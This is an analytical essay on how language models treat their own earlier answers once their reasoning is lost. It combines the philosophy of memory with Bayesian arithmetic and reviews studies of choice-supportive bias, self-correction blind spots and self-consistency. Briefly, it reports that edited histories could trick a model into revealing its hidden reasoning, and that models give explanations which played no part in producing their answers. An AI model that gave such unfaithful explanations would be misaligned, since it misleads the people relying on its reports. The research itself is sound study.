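An assistant that can still read the engineer's report should give its own answer of "1934" no extra weight, because the answer adds no evidence beyond the report. Suppose instead that the report and the assistant's reasoning about it are gone from the history, and only the sentence "the bridge opened in 1934" remains. If the assistant gave that sentence a likelihood ratio of 1, it would lose what it had learned from the report. If it trusted the sentence as much as it once trusted the report, it would be relying on a judgment it can no longer check. People also can't recall their reasons for much of what they know, and philosophers disagree about what memory entitles them to believe.

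### When assistants lose their reasoning

Models differ in whether their earlier reasoning is still in the context when the user's next message arrives. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of both keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. For older Opus and Sonnet models, and for Haiku models up to 4.5, the software removes it when the user sends a new message. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6. By default, its earlier models receive the visible conversation without the reasoning from previous turns, while GPT-5.6 models receive both.

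The newest assistants therefore lose their reasons less often than their predecessors did, but they still lose them, for example when the model changes in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's models cannot use reasoning that a different model family wrote. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so the software leaves it out without reporting an error. If a Claude model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback reads the first model's answers under the label "assistant" but has no access to the reasoning behind them.

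Editing the history can have the same effect. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if a developer rewrites an old tool result, OpenAI's software drops any reasoning that came after it. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request containing such an edit unless the developer agrees to lose the reasoning. In a help article also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says this defends against people who train rival models on Claude's reasoning, since editing the earlier text could trick Claude into printing it. Anthropic also warns that dropping reasoning can make later replies much longer, perhaps because the model has to redo the work.

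A bug in spring 2026 gave some idea of what happens when a model loses its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to its programming assistant that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model could still see the conversation but worked "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing things, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic attributes these symptoms to the bug, but it had also lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort for most of the same period, so the complaints alone do not show how much harm the missing reasoning did.

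Summaries remove more, but they sometimes keep the reasons. The default instructions for one of Anthropic's summarizing tools include recording "Decisions made and their rationale" and failed approaches and why they failed. But developers can replace these instructions or have a cheaper model write the summary. Anthropic also advises against using the tool for tasks that require precise recall of early details. Even turns kept word for word may lose their reasoning, depending on which of Anthropic's summarizing methods the developer uses.

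A model cannot always detect that part of its conversation history is missing. When Anthropic's software clears an old tool result, it leaves a placeholder marking the removal. But when it strips old reasoning, as it does for models that don't keep it, Claude receives the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there".

### The detective and the diary

In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett (2015) imagines a detective who studies some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later reports this to the chief of police without thinking about the clues, although he still remembers them. Years afterwards, having forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he finds Plum's name in his old diary. Barnett thinks the detective is then in the same position as the chief. Each has only the word of an earlier investigator and has to judge how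 reliable that investigator was.

Philosophers disagree about whether the detective was already in that position when he spoke to the chief from memory. On the diary model he was, because someone who seems to remember a conclusion has evidence only that they once reached it. How far they should believe it depends on how well their memory preserves past judgments and how often those judgments were right. Barnett traces this view to Descartes and finds it in several recent philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock. Pollock argued that because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, someone near the end of a long proof cannot be thinking of all its premises and must rely on seeming to remember the earlier steps.

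In Barnett's main objection to the diary model, someone forms one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. By Wednesday they have forgotten nothing, but they recall both beliefs without thinking about the reasons. The diary model has to treat the two beliefs alike, because the person seems to remember both equally well. Barnett replies that the bad reasons are still in the person's mind, so they could sensibly give up Tuesday's belief and keep Monday's. If they had instead forgotten everything and were reading two old diary entries, with the reasons on unopened pages, it would be irrational to believe one entry and doubt the other, because nothing they knew would favour either.

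Barnett also argues from what it means to hold a belief for a reason. The clues were the detective's reason for believing that Plum was guilty, and they remained so while he thought about other things. If the diary model were right, his reason would change from a fact about the crime to a fact about his own memory as soon as he recalled the conclusion. Barnett finds it implausible that people's reasons shift so much with their attention. When the detective reads the diary, by contrast, he forms a new belief, and his reason for it is the diary entry.

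### What survives forgetting

The main alternative is preservationism, which Barnett calls preservativism. On this view, memory retains a belief together with whatever justified it. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended it partly by appeal to mathematics, arguing that in a long proof memory supplies the earlier lines themselves, not premises about what the mathematician remembers having shown. Otherwise every long proof would rest partly on evidence about the mathematician's psychology.

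Barnett defends preservationism only for cases like the detective's report to the chief, in which the person still has their reasons. He considers forgotten evidence a harder problem and expects the diary model to be part of the solution. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, applies a related view to a belief whose source he has forgotten. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the World Series in 2005, but he was in Australia then and can't remember how he found out. He thinks the fact that they won became part of his evidence in 2005 and has been part of it ever since. He calls this a temporally extended view of rationality, because what he can rationally believe now depends on his history as well as his present state of mind.

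Weatherson adds that memory passes on a fact as evidence only if the person knew it in the first place. An assistant that read the date 1934 in a sound report and understood it correctly might meet this condition, while one that guessed the date would not, even though both would leave the same sentence in the transcript.

A puzzle by Frank Arntzenius tests such views. A traveller reaches Shangri La by a mountain path if a coin lands heads and by a sea path if it lands tails. If he came by sea, the guardians replace his memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who came by the mountains keeps his real memory, yet many philosophers think he should now be only 50 percent sure of his route, because he would have the same memory either way. Weatherson replies that this argument assumes the traveller's only evidence is how things now seem to him, which is the point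 in dispute. A model reading its history is in a similar situation, because developers can insert assistant messages that look the same as those the model wrote.

Brian Hedden takes the opposite side in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He argues that what a person should believe now depends only on their present perspective, and that their past self has no more special standing than other people. They should defer to their past self, as they would to anyone else, when they have reason to think that person was an expert. Hedden supports this partly with puzzles about personal identity, such as a case in which one person splits into two. He thinks we can decide what each of the resulting people should believe without settling which of them, if either, is the original. His view suits conversations in which one model takes over from another, because it applies whether or not the earlier answers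 count as the new model's own.

Beliefs that began with bad evidence are a problem for every view. Alvin Goldman imagined Sally, who read that broccoli is good for her and has since forgotten where. In one version she read it in a respected newspaper, and in another in a tabloid that she should have known not to trust. On Hedden's view and the diary model, if everything else about her present state is the same, her belief is equally reasonable in both versions. Sally can therefore make an unreasonable belief reasonable by forgetting where it came from. A preservationist avoids that result, but has to say that the Sally who read the tabloid should not hold the belief, even though she cannot now distinguish it by reflection from her well-founded ones.

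Barnett's argument about Monday's and Tuesday's beliefs doesn't help the preservationist here, because it relied on the person still having the bad reasons and being able to reject the belief on account of them. Once they have forgotten the reasons for both beliefs, they are in the same position as someone reading two diary entries, and it is hard to see how they could sensibly keep one and drop the other. Richard Feldman has approached such cases from the principle that a person's total evidence always justifies some attitude to a claim. Barnett accepts a similar principle but thinks it is less straightforward to apply to forgotten evidence than Feldman suggests.

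### Is a transcript a diary?

A transcript is a written record that the model rereads for each reply, which favours the diary model. But chat assistants are transformers, a type of neural network that also stores the results of its reading, and those results can contain more information than the words do.

A transformer processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer it computes lists of numbers, called states, which it can use through attention when processing later tokens. The software usually caches these states so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The states at each token depend on all the text before it. When the assistant writes "1934" after reading the report and the user's objection, the states at "1934" may therefore reflect how confidently the report gave the date, or that the user disagreed. Park and colleagues point out that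 two identical answers can have different states.

Models do use such stored states. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's prefill experiment, replacing the states for the user's question changed whether Llama-3.1-70B treated its opening words as someone else's, even though those words stayed the same. Park and colleagues' attention-blocking test gives a weaker hint. On bAbI, hiding an outdated answer made the models less accurate on average. If that position had supplied only the outdated word, one might expect hiding it to help, but the models may have used the word to work out what had changed.

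The states are not an independent source of evidence. Recomputing them with the same model and preceding text produces the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. They contain the model's interpretation of the text, which may include conclusions it never wrote down, but any information they hold about the bridge comes from the text or the model's training. While the full history remains, the model can draw on what it has already worked out or go back to the report itself.

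Anthropic notes that clearing a model's reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on, which implies that the model processes the rest of the conversation again without the reasoning. The answer still reads "1934", but the states that carried traces of the reasoning are replaced by new ones that can reflect only the remaining text. If that text includes the report, the model can work out the date again. Otherwise, it has only a record of its answer, without the reasons for it.

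When a summary replaces the whole conversation, the model computes all its internal states from that summary. It therefore cannot distinguish two conversations with identical summaries, even if one contained an engineer's report and the other a wild guess. OpenAI's encrypted summaries may preserve more of the reasons, but nobody outside the company can see how much.

Some philosophers would count the transcript as part of the model's memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has chronic memory loss and writes everything he needs in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes what is in the notebook even before he looks it up. Barnett doubts this, but says that if it is true, the notebook should also preserve Otto's reasons, as ordinary memory does. In Barnett's version, Otto has written down both a museum's address and who told him about it. A model's software supplies the transcript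 with every request, so the transcript is at least as close to memory as Otto's notebook. But a notebook that counts as memory can preserve only the reasons written in it, and the statement "the bridge opened in 1934" doesn't include any reasons for believing it.

Weatherson might still be right that a model that once knew the date has better evidence than one that guessed it. However, he says that his theory concerns only whether a belief is rational, not whether a wise person would hold it. A model that has a conclusion but not the reasons for it needs an answer to the second question. It cannot tell whether the conclusion began as knowledge, so it needs a policy that works reasonably well in either case.

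### What a bare conclusion is worth

A sensible policy is to give the conclusion the weight of the process that produced it, and to count it once. In the bridge example, suppose that 1932 and 1934 are equally likely beforehand, that the assistant's answer rested only on the engineer's report, and that the report is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the assistant passes on the report's date correctly with probability c, and otherwise gives the other year. If S is the surviving sentence "the bridge opened in 1934" and H is the claim that it did, the likelihood ratio of the sentence is

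$$\frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)} = \frac{0.9\,c + 0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,c + 0.9\,(1-c)}.$$

In the top line, either the report was right and the assistant copied it correctly, or the report was wrong and the assistant's mistake cancelled the error. If c is 0.9, the ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The surviving sentence is weaker evidence than the report, whose likelihood ratio was 9, because copying the date added a further chance of error, and a later summary of the summary adds another.

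| What the model has | Likelihood ratio for 1934 | Probability of 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| The report itself | 9 | 90% |
| A conclusion drawn from the report | 4.6 | 82% |
| The same conclusion after another summary, also 90% accurate | 3.1 | 76% |
| A conclusion that may equally have come from the report or from a guess | 1.9 | 66% |

In practice, the philosophers' views can lead to the same 82 percent. A preservationist would say that the assistant should be 90 percent confident of 1934 if it copied the date correctly, and 10 percent confident if it misread a report that gave 1932. The assistant no longer knows which happened, but it copies correctly nine times out of ten. Averaging the two confidence levels with those weights gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, which matches the diary model.

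The last row of the table applies this to forgotten bad evidence. A guess between the two years is right half the time, so if the conclusion was equally likely to have come from a guess or from the engineer's report, the assistant should be 66 percent confident. It will then trust a guess too much and a conclusion from the report too little, but over many such cases, 66 percent of its conclusions will be right. If the summary included the words "according to an engineer's report" and was accurate about that too, the assistant should be 82 percent confident.

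Software and models tend to copy conclusions, so the assistant should count the conclusion only once. The year 1934 might appear in the summary, in a photo caption and in a list of facts for a web page, all based on the same reading of the report. If the assistant treated these as independent, it would cube 4.6 and become 99 percent confident. Suppose the user then finds a newspaper from the time that supports 1932 with a likelihood ratio of 9. The assistant should reduce its confidence in 1934 from 82 to 34 percent. If it had counted the conclusion three times, it would still be 91 percent confident.

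Double counting can also occur when lost evidence is recovered. If the user pastes in the same engineer's report again, the assistant should return to 90 percent and stop counting its old conclusion, which adds no evidence beyond the report. Multiplying the ratios for the report and the conclusion would give 98 percent, as if two engineers had checked the date. To avoid this, the assistant has to recognise that its conclusion came from this report.

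Knowing that the date came from the report also matters if the user says that the report was about a different bridge. The conclusion then has no support, and the probability of 1934 should return to 50 percent. An assistant whose summary mentions the report can make that correction. One that has only the date lacks the link between the two, which a truth maintenance system would have stored. It may reasonably treat 1934 as a separate finding and remain 82 percent confident.

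## Experiments on how models treat their own earlier answers

A model that can still see the evidence for its answer should not become more confident in that answer by rereading it. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question twice and varying whether it can see its first answer the second time. Psychologists cannot run this experiment on people, because people remember their first answers.

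### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured the model's confidence by taking the probabilities it assigned to the options and rescaling them to match its accuracy on other questions as closely as possible. The model answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

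The model then saw the question again, followed by its first answer in its own turn of the conversation. In half of the conditions, that turn instead read "My answer is xx", and the user explained that xx had replaced the original answer. The user also passed on advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented this adviser and chose whether its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was just "xx".

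They compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. In the last column of the table, a positive number means the model was more confident than the ideal observer.

| Advice | First answer | Changes of mind | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.001 |
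| None | Shown | 0% | 0.210 |
| Agrees | Hidden | near 0% | 0.051 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | 0.090 |
| Opposes | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.300 |
| Opposes | Shown | 39.2% | 0.086 |

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. The two rows without advice give the cleanest comparison because the model received no new information in either. There, its confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 0.210 and never changed it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, in which people are more confident in an answer merely because they see that they gave it.

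A 21-point rise takes a model from 75 percent confidence to 96 percent, which multiplies the odds by 8. That increase would be right if an independent source with 89 percent accuracy had given the same answer. But Gemma's own answers were right about 75 percent of the time, and they came from knowledge that its initial confidence already reflected.

Larger models showed the same bias. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its mind 35.2 percent of the time when its answer was hidden and 0.7 percent when it was visible. It was overconfident by 0.136 when its answer was visible and underconfident by 0.154 when it was hidden. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.144 and 0.079. Inviting a model to change its answer may imply that the answer is wrong, which could explain the underconfidence and some of the gap between the two conditions. For OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it replies, the researchers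 could measure only changes of mind, which fell from 42.6 percent when the answer was hidden to 18.1 percent when it was visible.

### Copying, context and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its first answer by copying it from the transcript without rereading the question. They asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and put the wrong answer in its turn. The model changed that answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent when its turn contained the answer it had really given, so it must have been reading the question rather than blindly copying. A visible answer may still influence the model, since it left the wrong one in place about a quarter of the time. The figures average over all kinds of advice, which may account for some of those cases.

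Another possibility is that models give more weight to any text in the context than to what they learned in training. A model has to recall a real city's latitude from training, while its first answer is in the context. To put both the evidence and the answer in the context, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Accuracy was about the same as before, at 76 percent, and so was the bias. The model changed its answer in 33.2 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible.

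In another control, the user told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The effect disappeared. The model changed its answer in 31.3 percent of cases when the earlier answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible. The control prompt in the paper differs from the original only in the user's wording, so the earlier answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn. If so, its position in the transcript cannot explain the bias either.

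By Bayes' rule, the pattern should have been the reverse. Agreement from another model is a reason for slightly more confidence if that model does better than chance and makes at least some different mistakes. Gemma's own earlier answer gave it no new information, yet Gemma held on to that answer and gave no measurable weight to the other model's.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have a drive for consistency, and that they may treat a past choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, as people do according to some theories of confidence. This second idea is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own words as if someone better informed had written them.

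A model can reasonably stay consistent with its earlier words when they record a decision. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model makes a secret choice. When the researchers let the model pick an option at random and wrote the result into its history, its later preference matched that pick in about 99 percent of continuations. This is correct behaviour because the earlier pick determines the choice. But a model that has learned to stand by its choices in games and stories may do the same with facts, such as a city's latitude, which its earlier answers don't determine. The models' explanations also followed the random pick, so a model can give reasons that played no part in producing its answer.

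### Too much weight on opposing advice

Gemma kept its first answer too often when nobody objected, but changed it too easily when somebody did. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's, while agreeing advice changed it only 1.10 times as much. With the answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after subtracting the confidence boost from seeing the answer.

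The researchers also looked for the initial confidence at which opposing advice changed the model's mind half the time. For an ideal observer, this confidence equals the adviser's accuracy, because the two answers are then equally likely.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50 percent of the time on questions with two options is no better than a coin toss, yet after advice from one, Gemma dropped half of the answers in which it had been 77 percent confident. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was never right.

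Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to contradiction. The difference between 2.58 and 1.10 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model that overrated all advice equally would produce a similar gap. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident and treats an adviser that is 80 percent accurate as if it were 95 percent accurate. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 97.3 percent but rises to 99.4, which is 1.3 times the correct change. If the adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 69 percent but falls to 32, which is 2.8 times the correct change. The gap arises because agreement can't raise an already high confidence by much. Also, when the first answer was hidden, the models tested could not see that the advice contradicted anything they had said.

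The two errors partly offset each other in Gemma. When it could see its answer and the advice opposed that answer, its excess confidence was only 0.086, so an experimenter who tested only that combination would have found the model fairly well calibrated. GPT-4o's errors did not cancel in this way. Seeing its own answer made little difference when the advice opposed it. With the answer visible, GPT-4o still changed it in 83.8 percent of cases, compared with 87.9 percent when it was hidden, and was underconfident by 0.250.

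Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential, but they did not test this. They also checked whether the pattern extends beyond geography. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions also predicted its confidence and changes of mind on mathematics problems.

### Errors in the model's own reply

In these experiments the user invites the model to reconsider. In ordinary use, a model often has to notice a mistake unprompted, while it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the error is the sentence "The answer is 3". The model begins a new reply if that sentence is in the user's message, and continues from the sentence if it is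 in the model's own turn.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

If a model recovers from 80 percent of errors in user messages but only 20 percent of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 75 percent (1 − 20/80). Dividing by the recovery rate for user messages helps distinguish errors the model doesn't know how to correct from those it could correct but doesn't when they are in its own turn.

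The items ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and some contained real errors from models' solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not reason before replying. Tsui also measured 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, to roughly 7 percent. "But" and "However" helped less. None of these words contains arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to find the mistakes. However, "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, which could make a model abandon a correct answer. The experiment did not measure how often this would happen, because every item contained an error.

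A model may leave "The answer is 3" uncorrected without believing it. When a user makes a false statement, the model is expected to reply, and a correction is the natural reply. When the same sentence appears in the model's own turn, it reads like a finished answer, so the most likely continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the conversation. The blind spot may therefore combine misplaced trust in the model's own words with a habit of ending the turn.

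Tsui traces the problem to training data. The median example in ordinary collections of example answers contains no correction words, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections generated by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. These results fit the argument in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* that a model imitating polished experts learns not to interrupt itself.

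Experiments with planted errors also overstate how often a model misses an error because the error appears to be its own. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Moving the other errors to the user's message made no difference, and in many of those cases the model may not have known the right answer.

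### A spectral explanation and its assumptions

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They describe a model's writing as a process in which an internal state h changes at each step, and they ask whether a small error in that state grows or fades. For each step t, a matrix of derivatives J with subscript t describes how a small change in the previous state affects the new one. Over T steps these effects multiply:

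$$F = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1.$$

The spectral radius ρ of this product is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When the matrix is applied repeatedly, every error eventually fades if ρ is below 1; otherwise, at least one kind of error persists or grows. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

The theorem assumes that the derivatives are bounded, that no other eigenvalue equals the largest one, and that each state is the previous state plus an adjustment. A fourth assumption limits the size of each training update and matters only for a separate result about reinforcement learning. The third assumption is doubtful for transformers, which make such additions from one layer to the next at the same token, not from one token to the next.

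The proof also requires errors in the user's message to behave differently from errors in the model's turn. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a user's error enters as fixed text, while the model's own error disturbs its internal state. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter supplied both errors as fixed text. The proof therefore relies on a difference that was absent from the experiment it is meant to explain.

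Their explanation of "Wait" has a more basic problem. They measure a word's relative effect on the state by a number κ, and claim that the word triggers self-correction if and only if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The paper estimates κ for "Wait" at 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 that the formula gives when ρ is 0.95. But by the paper's own theorem, a model with ρ at 0.95 has no blind spot to correct. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and the paper calls it "vacuous". The derivation also contradicts itself, first finding that κ must be below the threshold and then concluding that it must be above.

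Their measurements do fit the theorem. They report ρ above 1.2 and blind spots above 60 percent for two text models trained on example answers, and ρ near 0.8 and blind spots below 10 percent for two trained with reinforcement learning. Tsui's explanation from training data predicts the same split without relying on the doubtful steps.

### When a label says that the model wrote it

If models favour their own answers, simply telling a model that it wrote an answer might make it reluctant to correct that answer. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models a fixed answer and varied one sentence, which attributed the answer to the model itself, to another assistant, or to an undisclosed source.

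On a seven-point reliability scale, 40 model versions rated the same answer on average 0.105 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another assistant's. That is less than 2 percent of the scale's range. Compared with leaving the source undisclosed, labeling the answer as their own raised ratings by 0.058 points and labeling it as another assistant's lowered them by 0.047, so nearly half of the gap may come from models marking down another assistant's answers. When the answer was wrong, the 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected it every time under either label.

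A perfect score leaves no room for a difference, so this comparison could not have detected a bias in correction. But Satla and Nagaraj also found no large effect on 60 harder reasoning questions, where a ceiling cannot explain the result. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered only 39 of the 50 that had objective answers. When 18 versions were given wrong answers to these questions, their final accuracy was 0.11 percentage points higher if the answers were labeled as their own rather than another assistant's (95 percent interval −1.25 to 1.45). Two other groups, of 10 and 13 versions, also did slightly better under their own label, by amounts consistent with no effect. A reluctance to correct themselves would have made these differences negative. When the supplied answer was right, the 18 versions ended with the right answer 1.46 points more often under their own label, which suggests at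 most a slight bias.

The age of the models doesn't explain it either. The 18 models included three versions of GPT-4o, in which Kumaran and colleagues had found a clear choice-supportive bias, and other models from 2024 and 2025. Newer training seems to have reduced the blind spot that Tsui measured, but the effect of labels is small in both old and new models.

The most important difference is probably where the answer appeared. For every label in the harder test, Satla and Nagaraj put it in the user's message, followed by a line such as "Stated source: You provided this candidate answer." The model had not provided it, and only that line in the conversation suggested that it had. Kumaran and colleagues placed the answer in a real assistant turn.

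The studies also used different kinds of answers. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model an answer it had just chosen and so already favored. Satla and Nagaraj picked a wrong option regardless of what the model would have said. For example, they supplied September 17 for a question whose correct answer was October 15, 1924. There is little reason to expect a model to stick with a date it would never have given. In the even-number task, Gemma usually rejected this kind of answer even when it appeared in a real assistant turn.

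A user's statement that another model wrote an answer can still remove the bias, but a statement that the model itself wrote it seems to do little to create the bias. In Kumaran and colleagues' control, a sentence crediting the answer to another model removed the bias, although the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn. To separate these influences, Satla and Nagaraj suggest letting a model produce an answer, giving it new evidence, and comparing its response with the one it gives when an identical history is supplied from outside.

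### How models represent their own turn

Experiments on models' internal states suggest why a real turn could have more influence than a label. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* compared the states that models produced when the same neutral text appeared in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of the 25 models, the state for the assistant message differed clearly from the other two, which were more alike. The paper calls this difference a self-index. The markers around the turn were enough to produce the difference, so the model did not need to have written the text.

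All seven models that could recognise their own messages had a self-index, but so did six that could not. To test whether recognition depended on the self-index, the researchers edited the states of six models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's. Before the edit, the models said "you" when asked who wrote their own messages, but afterwards they did so at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. Neither edit made the models worse at reporting a number from the message or multiplying two unrelated numbers.

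The self-index affects more than what models say about who wrote a message. In a guessing game, one player wrote that they had thought of a secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user did. Editing the self-index changed which role the models took, even though nobody had asked them who wrote the message.

Tsui found something similar for self-correction, using the subtraction method that Kumar and Chopra used for cues. The method gave a direction that separates errors in a model's own turn from the same errors in the user's message. When Tsui shifted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards the user's side, both generally corrected more errors in their own turn, while a random shift of the same size mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the models along this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

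In the 12 models without a self-index, assistant messages differed from user messages no more than user messages differed from system messages. If choice-supportive bias depends on the self-index, these models should show little of it. This prediction is untested because the researchers did not measure how confident their models were in earlier answers. Formatting could also matter. The template for Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it would claim its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if this block was left out.

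### Generating an answer and then judging it

Developers often have a model check its own work in a separate step. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how well ten models agree with themselves when they do this. A model first produces output meant to have a required property, then judges whether it does. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the new question.

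The researchers ran nearly 4,000 such trials on 491 concepts and scaled agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.89 when the models judged single examples of a concept and 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. The models sometimes rejected their own answers. For example, Gemini 2.5 listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

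Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's self-consistency score with how often it repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, higher consistency on a concept did not predict more errors on it. The comparison covered only ten models and did not experimentally control consistency, so it cannot establish that consistency causes errors. The researchers also could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

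A model's approval of its own answer is evidence for that answer only if the model is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. If a model is 75 percent confident in an answer, and it approves 95 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, its approval should raise its confidence only to 78 percent (a likelihood ratio of about 1.19). A rejection should lower its confidence to 43 percent, because the model is four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

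## In-context learning as inference from the conversation

An earlier answer can influence a model's output without changing its beliefs. To predict how a text continues, a model has to infer what kind of text it is and what kind of person wrote it. A transcript full of wrong answers suggests a writer who gets things wrong, and whose next answer will probably be wrong too. A model that continues the pattern may still encode the right answers.

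### Inferring the kind of text

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its context, without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The first two lines state that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and the third begins "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities and "a physicist" would also be true.

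Their explanation is that the model infers a latent concept, an unobserved feature that shapes the whole text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) credits them with proposing this view first. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. During training, a model predicts such documents better if it works out early on what kind of document it is reading, and it does the same with a prompt. If x is the context, y a continuation and c a concept, then

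$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

The prediction averages what each concept would predict, weighted by that concept's probability given the context. (Strictly, what each concept predicts also depends on the question that y answers.) By Bayes' rule, a concept gains weight when it makes the context more probable than other concepts do.

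Xie and colleagues proved that this works in an idealized setting. A hidden Markov model generates each training document by moving randomly between unobserved states and emitting a word at each one. The concept determines how likely each move is. A prompt made of separate examples differs from these documents because it jumps abruptly between examples, whereas biographies rarely jump from "German" to another person's name. If each example reveals more about the concept than these jumps obscure, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the model's predictions become as accurate as possible. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the data included the prompt's concept.

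They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their context, and larger networks did this better than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training data no more accurately. But the networks' accuracy changed with the order of the examples, which would not affect a reasoner that treated the examples as independent evidence. In some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few.

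### Wrong answers as evidence about the speaker

Suppose a model is continuing a transcript in which someone answers questions about the dates of bridges. The model assigns a 90 percent probability to the speaker being careful and getting 5 percent of dates wrong, and a 10 percent probability to the speaker being careless and getting 60 percent wrong. Each wrong answer is then 12 times as probable from a careless speaker as from a careful one.

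| Wrong answers so far | Probability that the speaker is careless | Probability that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 36% |
| 2 | 94% | 57% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 60% |

The model predicts more errors only because it has learned the right dates and can detect that the answers are wrong. If it had treated the answers as correct, it would have inferred that the speaker was careful.

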